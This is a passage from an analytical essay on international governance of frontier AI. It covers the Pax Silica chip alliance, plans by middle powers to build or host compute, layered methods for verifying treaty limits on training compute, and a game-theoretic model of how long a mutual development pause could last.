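Pax Silica is the American attempt to organise friendly states around these chokepoints. The United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Israel signed its founding declaration in December 2025. The State Department said the group aimed to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance that suppliers might exploit, and was not trying to isolate any one country.

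On 15 November 2026 the State Department announced another text, the San Francisco Declaration. Britain, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed it along with the original six. According to Voice of America (2026), the signatories promise to act together against economic coercion and supply disruptions, to stop the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, and to protect the ports, power and networks that the supply chain relies on. Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips, and the Netherlands, which makes the best lithography machines, did not sign.

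In Voice of America's paraphrase, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning replied that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposes "closed, exclusive groupings" in AI. The objection has some force, because a group that promises joint action on smuggling is plainly concerned with chips that go to China. It is less convincing as a matter of principle, since China has used its own supply chains to pressure others, and the Chinese cloud network that Weymouth describes, with 97 zones in 37 partner countries, is a looser bloc.

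Membership in Pax Silica hasn't protected all its members from US chip restrictions. One day after the declaration was announced, the new chip rule required licences for shipments to Singapore. It also requires them for the Emirates, except in deals involving only preapproved companies, and keeps Israeli chip designers from qualifying as "authorized", according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Three of the ten signatories therefore face new restrictions, while Japan and Britain do not. Ruggie's standard for multilateralism is that common rules apply to every member. Pax Silica meets that standard in its declarations, but not in the decisions that matter most to its members.

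Weymouth uses the term "techno-bloc" for a selective alliance of governments and companies that coordinates control over the inputs to AI. He identifies three ways of taking part. The United States and China combine export controls with support for their own industries. Smaller states trade money, energy or light regulation for access, as the Emirates did when they agreed to American security standards in return for Nvidia chips. The European Union uses its market by requiring any company that serves European users to follow its AI Act.

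Weymouth argues that blocs form because governments fear the power of AI companies, which existing trade rules can't restrain. This explains European regulation and the Gulf deals fairly well, but it explains the chip controls less well, since they target a rival state and have cost American companies sales. Blocs might also be more useful to an agreement than he expects. A group that controls most of the supply chain could jointly promise China access to chips in return for limits, and could keep that promise more easily than the whole world could. Nothing in the published declaration suggests that Pax Silica's members have considered this.

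### Companies as parties

Weymouth calls the leading AI firms "digital warlords" because they decide who may use advanced AI and on what terms. Nvidia's programming interface is the industry's de facto standard, and OpenAI's terms of use apply wherever its customers are. If a dozen such companies adopted a rule, it would apply to most of the world's users without a treaty. Cloud companies can also see who is renting large amounts of computing power and cut a customer off, so an agreement would need their help.

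Companies can also resist government controls. Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just within the American limits, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has publicly opposed strict controls. Weymouth observes that earlier multinationals mostly lobbied for open markets, while frontier AI companies increasingly side with their governments. This could help or hinder an AI agreement, because companies close to a government may help it keep a promise or persuade it not to make one.

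The warlord comparison goes too far in one respect, since governments can control these companies when they choose to. Chip rules determine where Nvidia may sell, and BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute* reports that South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers suspended some shipments to China after the latest rule. Governments' willingness to act has varied. The Commerce Department said in early 2025 that it would replace the Diffusion Rule but did not do so until November 2026. Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips meanwhile reached data centres used by Chinese AI companies. In the end the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule.

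Export rules also cover only what leaves the country or serves foreign customers, so they don't limit what American developers train at home. To commit its companies to a limit, the United States would need a domestic rule that the next president and Congress would keep, and a rival can't easily judge whether they would. China has more direct authority over its firms, and Weymouth says it requires them to follow national priorities. That authority makes a Chinese promise easier both to carry out and to reverse.

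### What can middle powers do?

Countries with little frontier compute can regulate the AI they import, join a great power's bloc or try to build frontier AI together. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Abecassis, Barry and colleagues argue for building it together. They think these countries will otherwise either depend on American or Chinese suppliers, who can copy their data, raise prices or cut them off, or go without those systems and fall behind economically and militarily.

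The blueprint proposes a partnership with a few central sites, shared funding and licences for members, loosely modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and on the aircraft maker Airbus. It projects these costs, in billions of dollars:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leading training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| One leading computing cluster | 3.0 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

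The projections assume that costs will keep growing at their past rates, 2.4 times a year for training runs and 1.9 times a year for clusters. Each figure leaves out salaries and covers a single run or cluster, not a year's budget. The blueprint acknowledges that the underlying data are weak and that others expect much higher costs. Anthropic's chief executive, for instance, predicted that training runs would cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026.

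The larger omission is research. Denain and Wu found that final training runs used about 10% to 23% of three developers' research compute. At those ratios, if the partnership made one $6.6 billion run in 2028, it would spend roughly $29 billion to $66 billion on research compute that year. The European Union's commitments, which the blueprint counts among its foundations, total a little over €20 billion. The partnership might spend less by copying known methods, but then it would be following the frontier, which the blueprint says is not enough.

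Its other assumptions are also doubtful. It expects five European "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues found in June 2026 that nobody had started building them. It notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who have moved to American companies and may not want to leave.

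The most serious objection is that the partnership would still run on American chips, according to the blueprint's own notes. Washington could therefore cut off a project meant to protect its members from being cut off. The Diffusion Rule would have placed France and Germany in the top group and capped chip exports to Poland, which could have split a European partnership at the start. A third frontier developer might also make a race harder to stop. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more teams usually mean more danger. But a partnership with its own frontier models would have something to offer in a negotiation, and its members might agree to restraint more readily than the two rivals.

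Phillips-Robins and colleagues, by contrast, want the United States to lead a loose network of democracies that together build data centres, secure the supply chain and set common safety standards. They argue that coalitions without the United States would lack the scale to compete with China or would depend on partners with different values. The United States also needs allies, because its power grid is short of capacity and many voters oppose data centres.

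They modeled the finances of a 100-megawatt data center in ten countries. In the United States, it would be worth about $10 billion over its life. A year's delay would cost about $550 million, more than if electricity prices doubled. They estimate that the project would take 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. They therefore advise governments to speed up permits and grid connections instead of paying subsidies. The estimates rest mostly on public data and leave out the effects of the war with Iran, which they think could push the Emirates from first place to sixth. A site of this size is also too small for frontier training. The model is a reasonable guide to where companies will build, but it can't show that hosting a data center gives a government influence over AI.

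Phillips-Robins and colleagues concede that a data center on allied soil would still belong largely to an American company and depend on foreign chips and updates, which is the dependence the Oxford blueprint warns about. Their plan also assumes that the US government wants to share computing power. On 20 November 2026, Trump said that the United States would not allow its companies to build data centers abroad. If that becomes policy, most of the coalition's computing power will stay in the United States. A coalition meant to keep democracies ahead gives China another reason to reject limits, although Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a clear lead would leave democracies under less pressure to cut corners on safety.

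Both plans treat middle powers mainly as places to put data centers, but the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea already control steps in chipmaking that both great powers need. Together they could agree to cooperate with American controls only if China receives a serious offer, or only if they get a seat in the negotiations. So far they have mostly followed Washington, which Taiwan and South Korea also depend on for defense.

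## Could states check each other's compliance?

States that distrust each other will accept a limit on frontier AI only if each can tell whether the other is keeping it. Most proposals would check this by monitoring compute, which is easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. Sastry and colleagues attribute this to four properties:

- Compute is detectable. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, which need large buildings and a lot of electricity.
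- It is excludable, because a government can keep a physical chip away from a buyer.
- It is quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips and work out how many FLOP they can perform.
- Its supply chain is concentrated, so a few companies could report almost every new chip.

Algorithms, data and trained models are harder to control than compute because they are easy to copy. But monitoring compute can miss some specialised models that could be dangerous without needing much of it.

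*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two jobs: checking that owners use their declared chips as they claim, and making sure that nobody has enough undeclared chips to break the rules.

### Following one data centre

A country that had signed a treaty against training runs above 10^26 FLOP could break it in about five weeks with a data centre of 100,000 H100s, which would draw about 100 megawatts. An H100 is rated at about 10^15 FLOP a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At a third of that speed, one chip performs about 10^22 FLOP in a year and the whole site about 10^27, ten times the treaty's limit.

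The table lists the layers of checks such a site might face. The readiness column mostly follows Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which rates 20 mechanisms from deployable today to speculative.

| Layer | What it shows | What it exposes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | What the owner admits to having and doing | Site, size and purpose | Ready |
| Chip registry | Who should have each chip | Suppliers and total capacity | Needs engineering, but no new research |
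| Inspection | Whether the chips are there and working | Layout, security and possibly military use | Ready |
| Location checks | Roughly where a running chip is | Little else | Prototypes exist |
| Power and satellite monitoring | That a large site exists and how busy it is | Level of activity | Ready for large sites |
| Training records | Which runs used the chips | Code, data and weights, unless protected | Needs research |
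| Devices near the chips | Whether traffic or power use fits the declared work | Potentially everything, if badly designed | Perhaps two years for an early version |
| Devices in the chips | How much they calculated, and perhaps what | Potentially everything, if badly designed | Five to eight years |
| Informants, interviews and spying | Secret projects and false records | Whatever the staff know | Ready, but of uncertain effect |

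The owner begins by declaring the site, its chips and the training it plans. Ansari notes that existing compute rules go little further than this, because they rely on companies' own figures. Although a declaration proves nothing by itself, it makes any unlisted chip or training run a violation, whatever its purpose.

A registry then records each chip's serial number and owner from the factory onward. Inspectors still need a way to test whether the chips are where the registry lists them. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest that officials pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send in those chips. If a site had 100,000 registered chips and 1,000 of them had gone elsewhere, a request for 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. The burden would be tolerable, because data centres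 replace faulty chips anyway. One American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45% of its chips a year, which would be 450 chips a year at a site of this size.

Inspectors can also visit sites. Avellar and Grunewald rate visits as highly effective but invasive. They cite a 2026 allegation by US prosecutors that three men linked to Supermicro had helped smuggle servers to China and had shown inspectors dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers. Inspectors therefore need to test that the chips work, which brings them closer to seeing what the chips are used for. If the site also serves the armed forces, a visit may reveal more than whether the state is complying, a problem that has blocked many arms agreements.

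Location checks reveal much less. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within one millisecond must come from within 150 kilometres. Researchers have built a basic prototype for the H100, and Nvidia is developing a version for its newer Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for development and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. The method works only when a chip is running and connected, and a well-equipped state might be able to distort the timing.

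Satellites would easily spot a site of this size, and its electricity use would show roughly how busy the chips were, but not what they were computing. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from measurements such as power and network use, but found no systematic test of the software against an owner trying to deceive it.

To find out what the site trained, inspectors would need its records. During training, the developer would regularly save the model's weights and log the data used between saves. Inspectors would later rerun a few of these segments and check that they got the same weights. They would need a separate cluster that both countries trust not to leak the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes this requirement as hard to meet.

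Inspectors would also have to add up the declared work and confirm that too little capacity was left over for a banned run. At this site, the records would have to account for more than 90% of the year's computation, or 99.9% if the treaty's limit were 10^24 FLOP. If inspectors believed that the chips had run at 30% of their rated speed when they had really run at a third, that small error would be enough to hide a run of 10^26 FLOP. Baker and colleagues list estimating the percentage of rated speed among the unsolved problems.

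Devices beside the chips could make false records harder to produce. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data centre and the outside world instead of every chip. A device on the link would time-stamp all traffic and store a hash of it, a short code from which nobody can recover the content. On request, the owner would have to show that the declared work matches that traffic. Other designs would tap the connections between chips or seal a second processor in each chip's case. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one sealed version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips.

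Building meters into the chips would take longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them, and another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. Today's chips have some security features, but these mainly protect cloud customers from one another and would not stop an owner from tampering with the hardware.

Each government would also worry about who made the devices. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could supply its own security processor, and the device would lock if the two processors gave different results. They also suggest having experts examine a random sample of finished devices. If 1,000 devices were compromised, testing one in every thousand devices would give a 63% chance of finding at least one of them.

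Whistleblowers, staff interviews and spying add further layers of verification without new technology, and they can uncover undeclared sites as well as false records. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an American financial regulator's programme that pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. It is unclear how well rewards would work in a secretive state with a small and loyal staff.

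Researchers disagree about how soon states could check each other's compliance, though less than it first appears. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) think that states could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature. But Harack and colleagues would install monitoring hardware in data centres, so states would not have to wait for a new generation of chips.

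Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace missing technology. An early agreement is therefore technically possible but politically harder, because each side would have to let inspectors see more. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers of verification until research has advanced considerably.

### How much could hidden chips do?

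Most of these checks work only on chips that inspectors know about. The table shows how much training a hidden stock of chips would allow in a year, again assuming they run at a third of the H100's rated speed. The comparisons use published figures for DeepSeek-V3 and Epoch AI's estimates for the other models.

| Hidden H100s | FLOP in a year | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.7×10^23 | 5% of DeepSeek-V3's training |
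| 100 | 10^24 | A third of DeepSeek-V3's |
| 1,000 | 10^25 | Half of GPT-4's |
| 10,000 | 10^26 | One and a half times GPT-5's |
| 100,000 | 10^27 | Twice Grok 4's |

These amounts would be less than half as large at 15% of the rated speed, and three times as large at 50% with 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the H100's speed. Epoch AI sees economic reasons to keep training runs under about nine months at present, but a cheater might accept longer ones if a treaty had slowed everyone else.

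Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for checking or limiting AI development, four of which set a hard cap on training compute, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Breaking the lowest cap within a year would take about 100 hidden H100 chips, and breaking the highest in that time would take about 100,000. The lowest cap comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who want to halt progress towards superintelligence. The treaty would also ban keeping more than 16 H100s together outside a monitored site.

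Satellites can find the larger sites in this range but not the smaller ones. Data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100s, have cooling equipment that is conspicuous for a building of their size. In the one open study that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, an automated search of satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a state could deliberately hide even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

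There are enough untraced chips to fill such a site. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that roughly a million chips have no known owner. The smuggled chips in China alone would be enough for more than a dozen training runs the size of Grok 4's each year if one project controlled them all.

A high cap is therefore much easier to verify than a low one. Breaking a limit of 10^27 FLOP within a year would take a hidden site as large as the imagined data centre, while breaking a limit of 10^24 FLOP would take a few racks. With 2025 methods, though, a run just over the lower limit would produce a model far weaker than many already in use, so small violations might matter little at first.

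### Better algorithms

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. Under a fixed cap on training compute, models trained within the limit would therefore become more capable every year, and a hidden project would need fewer chips to match any given model.

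The table shows how many hidden H100s it would take to train, within a year, a model that matches one requiring 10^26 FLOP when the agreement begins. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) assumes the slower rate for a world where a treaty restricts research.

| Years after the agreement | Methods improve 3 times a year | Methods improve 1.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
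| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 3,300 | 6,700 |
| 2 | 1,100 | 4,400 |
| 3 | 370 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 40 | 1,300 |

At the faster rate, a site that satellites would probably spot shrinks enough within two years that they would probably miss it. That rate is a 2024 estimate, and it may be too low now that AI systems do part of the research.

A small hidden project would not necessarily overtake anyone, since rivals with more chips can use better algorithms too. The greater danger is a system that can do serious harm without being the best in the world.

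Governments could lower the cap as methods improve, but this would restrict more lawful work and make the cap easier to break in secret. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that makes frontier AI more capable. Such a ban is much harder to verify than a limit on chips. Scher cites a finding that about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity to develop than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no way to find all clusters of that size.

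A secret research team would still face two obstacles. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most valuable methods help only at scale, so the team would need more chips to find out which ideas worked. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, which makes interviews and informants practical. Both obstacles shrink as AI systems take over research, because copies of a model are easier to hide than people and could look for methods that need fewer experiments.

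### Other ways around a compute limit

A developer could split training between sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that companies have already trained several frontier models across more than one data centre, and newer methods need much less communication between sites. Splitting training is not evidence of cheating, because companies could also do it to use spare electricity in several regions, as Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* suggests.

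Rahman calculates that a determined developer could exceed every existing or proposed threshold by using sites that are each too small to require registration. The calculation extrapolates far beyond existing experiments. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, the largest models trained over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier models. Splitting a run also wastes compute, so the developer needs more chips and probably more people who know about them. Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips rather than buildings. Rahman likewise expects that a chip registry, combined with informants, surprise inspections and intelligence work, could make such training detectable again.

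A cap that counts only initial training also misses part of what now makes models capable. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make successful behaviour more likely. Much of the compute goes into the attempts, which resemble ordinary use of a model. Developers can also adapt a finished model, typically using less than 1% of the original training compute, or get better answers by letting it calculate for longer.

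One remedy is to cap each stage of training. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for later training. Another is to slow the connections between groups of chips, so that each group can run models for users but can't easily join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart find this promising, but progress in distributed training makes it less effective. Accounting for all of a site's computation, whatever its purpose, is more dependable, but it requires monitoring ordinary commercial use as well. Scher and colleagues accept that controls on use would be more invasive and want to stop training before any model is dangerous enough to need them.

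Chips that companies sold before an agreement are the hardest to control. A registry can track new chips from a handful of factories, but many older ones passed through resellers who may have kept poor records. When states join, they would have to declare the chips they know of and let others search for the rest.

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that this is a one-off task if no new chips escape. At the current rate of growth, new chips may also soon outnumber the old ones. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the number of hidden chips, not on their share of the total. They are right as long as algorithms improve, because the same hidden chips can then train a better model each year.

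### Which tasks need intrusive checks?

The five tasks of coordination differ greatly in how much states would have to reveal.

- Sharing information about incidents needs no access to data centres. A state could stay silent about an accident, and the others would have to rely on informants and their own intelligence to find out.
- Common testing standards need no inspectors if they only set a format. If the results decide whether a company may release a model, the other side must also know that the tested model is the one in use. Both sides could run the test in a sealed part of a chip that keeps the model secret from the tester. Scher and Thiergart expect simple versions of this soon, but doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a hostile state.
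- Sharing chips requires checks on where they are and who uses them, which expose relatively little. Sharing access to models over the internet requires less, because the provider keeps the chips and can cut a user off.
- Joint development lets members' staff see the work from inside. The members would need to search each other's territory only if they had also promised to do no frontier work elsewhere.
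- Limits on development need nearly every layer. For a cap near today's frontier, states could start with declarations, inspectors and satellites. A much lower cap, or a ban on research, would depend heavily on informants, spies and close monitoring of scientists at work.

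## How long could a limit on AI development last?

A limit on AI development that works when it is signed may stop working later, because states keep accumulating chips. A state that cheats in the third year of a pause has far more compute for its secret project than one that cheats in the first month. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival countries and calculates how long both would want to keep it. In the main example, this is just under 19 months. Many of the inputs are assumptions, so the figure is a poor forecast, but the model helps show what determines how long an agreement lasts.

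A longer pause leaves more time for safety research. In Gan's simulation, the chance of a catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, but falls to 27% if they first pause for 12 months, 7% for 24 months and 2.3% for 36 months. These figures are based partly on a judgement by the forecasting group AI Futures Project that full-speed development in one country carries a 75% risk. They also assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other's AI. Without that assumption, the risk after a 24-month pause is 79% rather than 7%.

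### How a follower catches up

In the model, one country leads and the other is six months behind. The follower does its own research, which speeds up as it gets more compute and better models. It also picks up methods from the leader, a process Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower catches up.

If the leader stops, the follower therefore needs more than six months to draw level. In a simplified version, where the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the catch-up time is

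T = ln(1 + u)/δ

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops. If diffusion supplies four-fifths of the follower's progress at that point, u is 4 and catching up takes about twice as long as the original lead. The full model uses a catch-up time of 12 months, again from the AI Futures Project, which implies that diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first.

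A mutual pause freezes both countries' capability, so the visible gap between them stays the same, but their compute keeps growing. In the model, it doubles every six months. (Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, which implies slightly slower growth.) At the model's rate, a secret project that starts a year into the pause has four times the compute of one that starts on the first day. Because of diminishing returns, this only doubles the speed of its research, but it still catches up in 8.6 months instead of 12.

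The leader's response window is the time it has to react to a breakout, meaning secret development beyond the agreed limit. It equals the catch-up time minus any delay before the leader can restart its own research.

### What deterrence costs

Gan then asks whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring to deter a breakout. Each country values the possible outcomes as follows:

- a breakout that nobody stops in time: B = 3.2
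- keeping the agreement: C = 2.5
- an open race: R = 1.0
- waiting while the rival advances: 0.6

A country that discovers a breakout would restart its own programme, because racing is better for it than waiting. Its threat to do so is therefore believable.

Monitoring has an intensity m, the average number of times a month that it would expose a secret project. The chance of exposing one within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). A cheat gets B if it escapes notice and R if it doesn't, so cheating doesn't pay if

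m ≥ ln[(B − R)/(C − R)]/w

With Gan's values, the logarithm is 0.383, so m must be at least 0.032 for a 12-month window and at least 0.064 for a six-month window.

Each country must also prefer the agreement, after paying for the monitoring, to an open race. If k is the price of one unit of monitoring, this means

m ≤ (C − R)/k

Cooperation is possible only while the monitoring needed for deterrence costs no more than each country gains from cooperating. With k at 27, neither country will pay for a monitoring level above 0.056. The level needed for deterrence equals that limit when the window is 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

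| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Value of the agreement after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window shrinks to 6.89 months at month 18.9. At month 24, enough monitoring could still deter a breakout, but both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring.

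Deterrence is fairly weak even before then. On the first day, the cheapest monitoring that works would expose only 32% of breakouts in time. That is enough to deter cheating because a country would gain 0.7 if its breakout succeeded and lose 1.5 if it were exposed in time, but a government might not accept a 68% chance that a breakout would succeed. Reducing that chance to 50% would require an m of 0.058 at the start, already slightly more than either country would pay.

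### What would change the date

The table shows how long cooperation lasts when one input changes.

| Change | Last month in which both would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None (main example) | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never possible |
| Both sides do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
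| Follower has as much compute as the leader | never possible |
| Leader would win 60% of control in a race, not 50% | 2.9 |

With half-price monitoring, the model stops applying at month 31.8, but the agreement does not fail then. The planned pause lasts 36 months, so the leader would restart on schedule before a breakout begun after month 31.8 could succeed.

Under matched safety research, the follower commits to as much safety work as the leader, and inspectors verify it. In the simulation, this cuts the remaining risk of a 36-month pause by about a third. Gan applies the same cut to the 10% risk of cooperation in the main example, which raises the value of the agreement from 2.5 to 2.6. This makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile, so a window of 5.44 months is enough.

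If the follower had as much compute as the leader but were still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. The leader and follower could reach an agreement if monitoring were half the price, but not at full price.

China is somewhere between these cases. The Institute for Progress estimates that US developers have 16 times as much training compute as Chinese developers. If that is right and both countries use compute equally well, Gan's diminishing returns imply that China's own research would run at about a quarter of the US speed, compared with 13% for the follower in the main example. Interpolating between Gan's results gives an agreement that lasts about nine months. This rough calculation suggests that 19 months may be too long an estimate for the US and China, the two countries that matter most.

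Gan assumes the values of the outcomes and the cost of monitoring, and writes that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The leader might also be the one to cheat, and in the main example Gan simply assumes that the follower would have 12 months to respond. If that window also shrinks as compute grows, cooperation may end at month 12.4.

Cooperation can fail when the assumed danger of an open race is either very high or fairly low. The main example gives a race a 40% chance of catastrophe. At the 80% used in the simulation, the leader would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart isn't credible and no amount of monitoring deters a breakout. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and cooperation becomes possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If a race carries only a 28% risk, the gains from cooperating barely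 outweigh the burden of monitoring, and the agreement fails almost at once.

In the model, being overtaken also counts as a decisive loss. But in the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the frozen leader and then falls back to second, because it has less compute and, once ahead, nobody to learn from. A breakout is therefore dangerous only if even a temporary lead is valuable, for instance because the follower could use it for a military or cyber attack.

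Compute growth and the price of monitoring changed the date most among the inputs that Gan varied one at a time in a supplement. Doubling the technology's development time moved the date only from month 18.9 to 19.1. Gan treats compute growth as given, but the window shrinks only because compute grows. A cap on installing new chips would therefore seem to stop the window from shrinking, since a project that started in the third year would have no more compute than one that started on the first day. Better algorithms could still shrink it. A chip cap would also cost far more than a pause in training, because companies need new chips to serve customers, and China would probably refuse a cap that froze the American lead.

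### When should a limit end?

A treaty could account for a shrinking window by tightening its rules over time. For example, requiring inspectors to expose a breakout within ten months would be adequate at the start of Gan's pause but too slow a year later, when the follower needs only 8.6 months.

Great powers could also agree to a series of short pauses. If a pause is shorter than the time the follower needs to catch up, the leader restarts before a cheating follower can pass it, even with no monitoring. In Gan's example, the first pause could last almost 12 months, the second 8.6 months and the third about 6.5 months. Each renewal would require proof that the follower had not used the previous pause to advance, and the follower would have no similar protection against the leader. A fixed end date helps with short pauses, but in the repeated game, knowing which round is last undermines cooperation.

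For an agreement that caps training compute, Finke separates relaxation conditions, which raise the cap, from termination conditions, which end the agreement. Past treaties offer little guidance on termination, since none of those Finke surveyed lists conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They mainly regulate how a dissatisfied member can leave.

| Treaty | Duration | Notice for withdrawal | Who has withdrawn |
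|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least 14 years | 2 years | Japan |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years at first | 3 months | North Korea |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | 6 months | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | 3 months | Nobody |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | No end date | 1 year, after the first 4 years | Nobody |
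| START I, 1991 | 15 years | 6 months | Nobody |
| New START, 2010 | 10 years, plus up to 5 | 3 months | Nobody, but Russia suspended its participation |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | No end date | 1 year, after the first 3 years | United States, twice |

(Finke gives six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its text requires three.)

Finke judges conditions for relaxing a limit mainly by how accurately they track the danger, and then by how much sovereignty they leave to members, how easily states can verify them and whether they have worked before. A fixed end date is familiar and easy to verify, but the limit then expires whether or not the danger has fallen. Developers who expect the limit to lapse can also spend its last months preparing to race. An absence of AI accidents is only weak evidence that more powerful systems would be safe, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could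 cause accidents on purpose. If the condition were a joint global project that included a particular state, that state could keep the limit in force by refusing to join.

The only condition that Finke rates highly for accuracy is progress in preparedness, meaning safety research and society's ability to cope with advanced AI. A council of experts could judge that progress by estimating the chance of catastrophe over the next 25 years with and without the agreement. But governments might weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the council, or be more or less cautious, and would then see its verdict as a loss of sovereignty.

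The council could instead answer narrower questions, such as whether developers can prove that a system meets a safety requirement, explain all of its outputs or make it withstand attempts at misuse. Passing such a test may be weaker evidence of safety than it appears. In one trial that Finke cites, testers spent 3,000 hours on a system and none got harmful answers in all ten test cases, but in an open challenge several people did so within five days.

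Since nobody can yet write a good condition, Finke would leave the task to a new organisation. The cap would apply for five years while the organisation drafted conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members could not agree on them by then, they could extend the cap by two years or let the agreement end. A state that wants to race could simply reject every proposal and wait. Finke suggests that only some members might need to consent, but that would hardly help if the United States or China refused.

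Five years is also the length of the pause in Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, and three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's main example. The comparison with Gan's example is inexact because Finke's cap would let AI improve through better algorithms, while Gan's pause stops all capability research. But hidden projects would benefit from growing compute under either arrangement. A five-year term would probably need much cheaper monitoring or a limit on new chips.

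### How much notice?

Finke would let a member withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events occurred. The four months are based on the case of a state outside the agreement that was far behind but has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the cap. That state would still need a data centre, and the fastest frontier one so far took about four months to build. A member that gave notice when construction began would therefore be free to train larger models just as the outsider's site was ready. The notice period would have to be shorter if data centres could be built faster or the cap covered smaller sites.

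This reasoning gives a maximum period, but the other members also need a minimum so that they have time to restart their own work before the departing state gets ahead. Gan considers restart delays of up to two months, so a four-month period could satisfy both limits.

If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out a withdrawal clause, citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and the disputed withdrawals from other treaties. The naval example supports a long minimum term better than a ban on leaving, since Japan left by giving the notice the treaty required.

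Leaving out a withdrawal clause would not settle whether members could withdraw. Helfer (2012), in *Terminating Treaties*, explains that under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a member of a treaty with no such clause can withdraw only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Even then, the member must give 12 months' notice. One of the lawyers who prepared the convention thought that disarmament treaties should continue indefinitely, but his colleagues disagreed about such categories and the final text leaves them out. A legal argument would probably not stop a government that believed its survival was at stake.

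### Does easy exit weaken an agreement?

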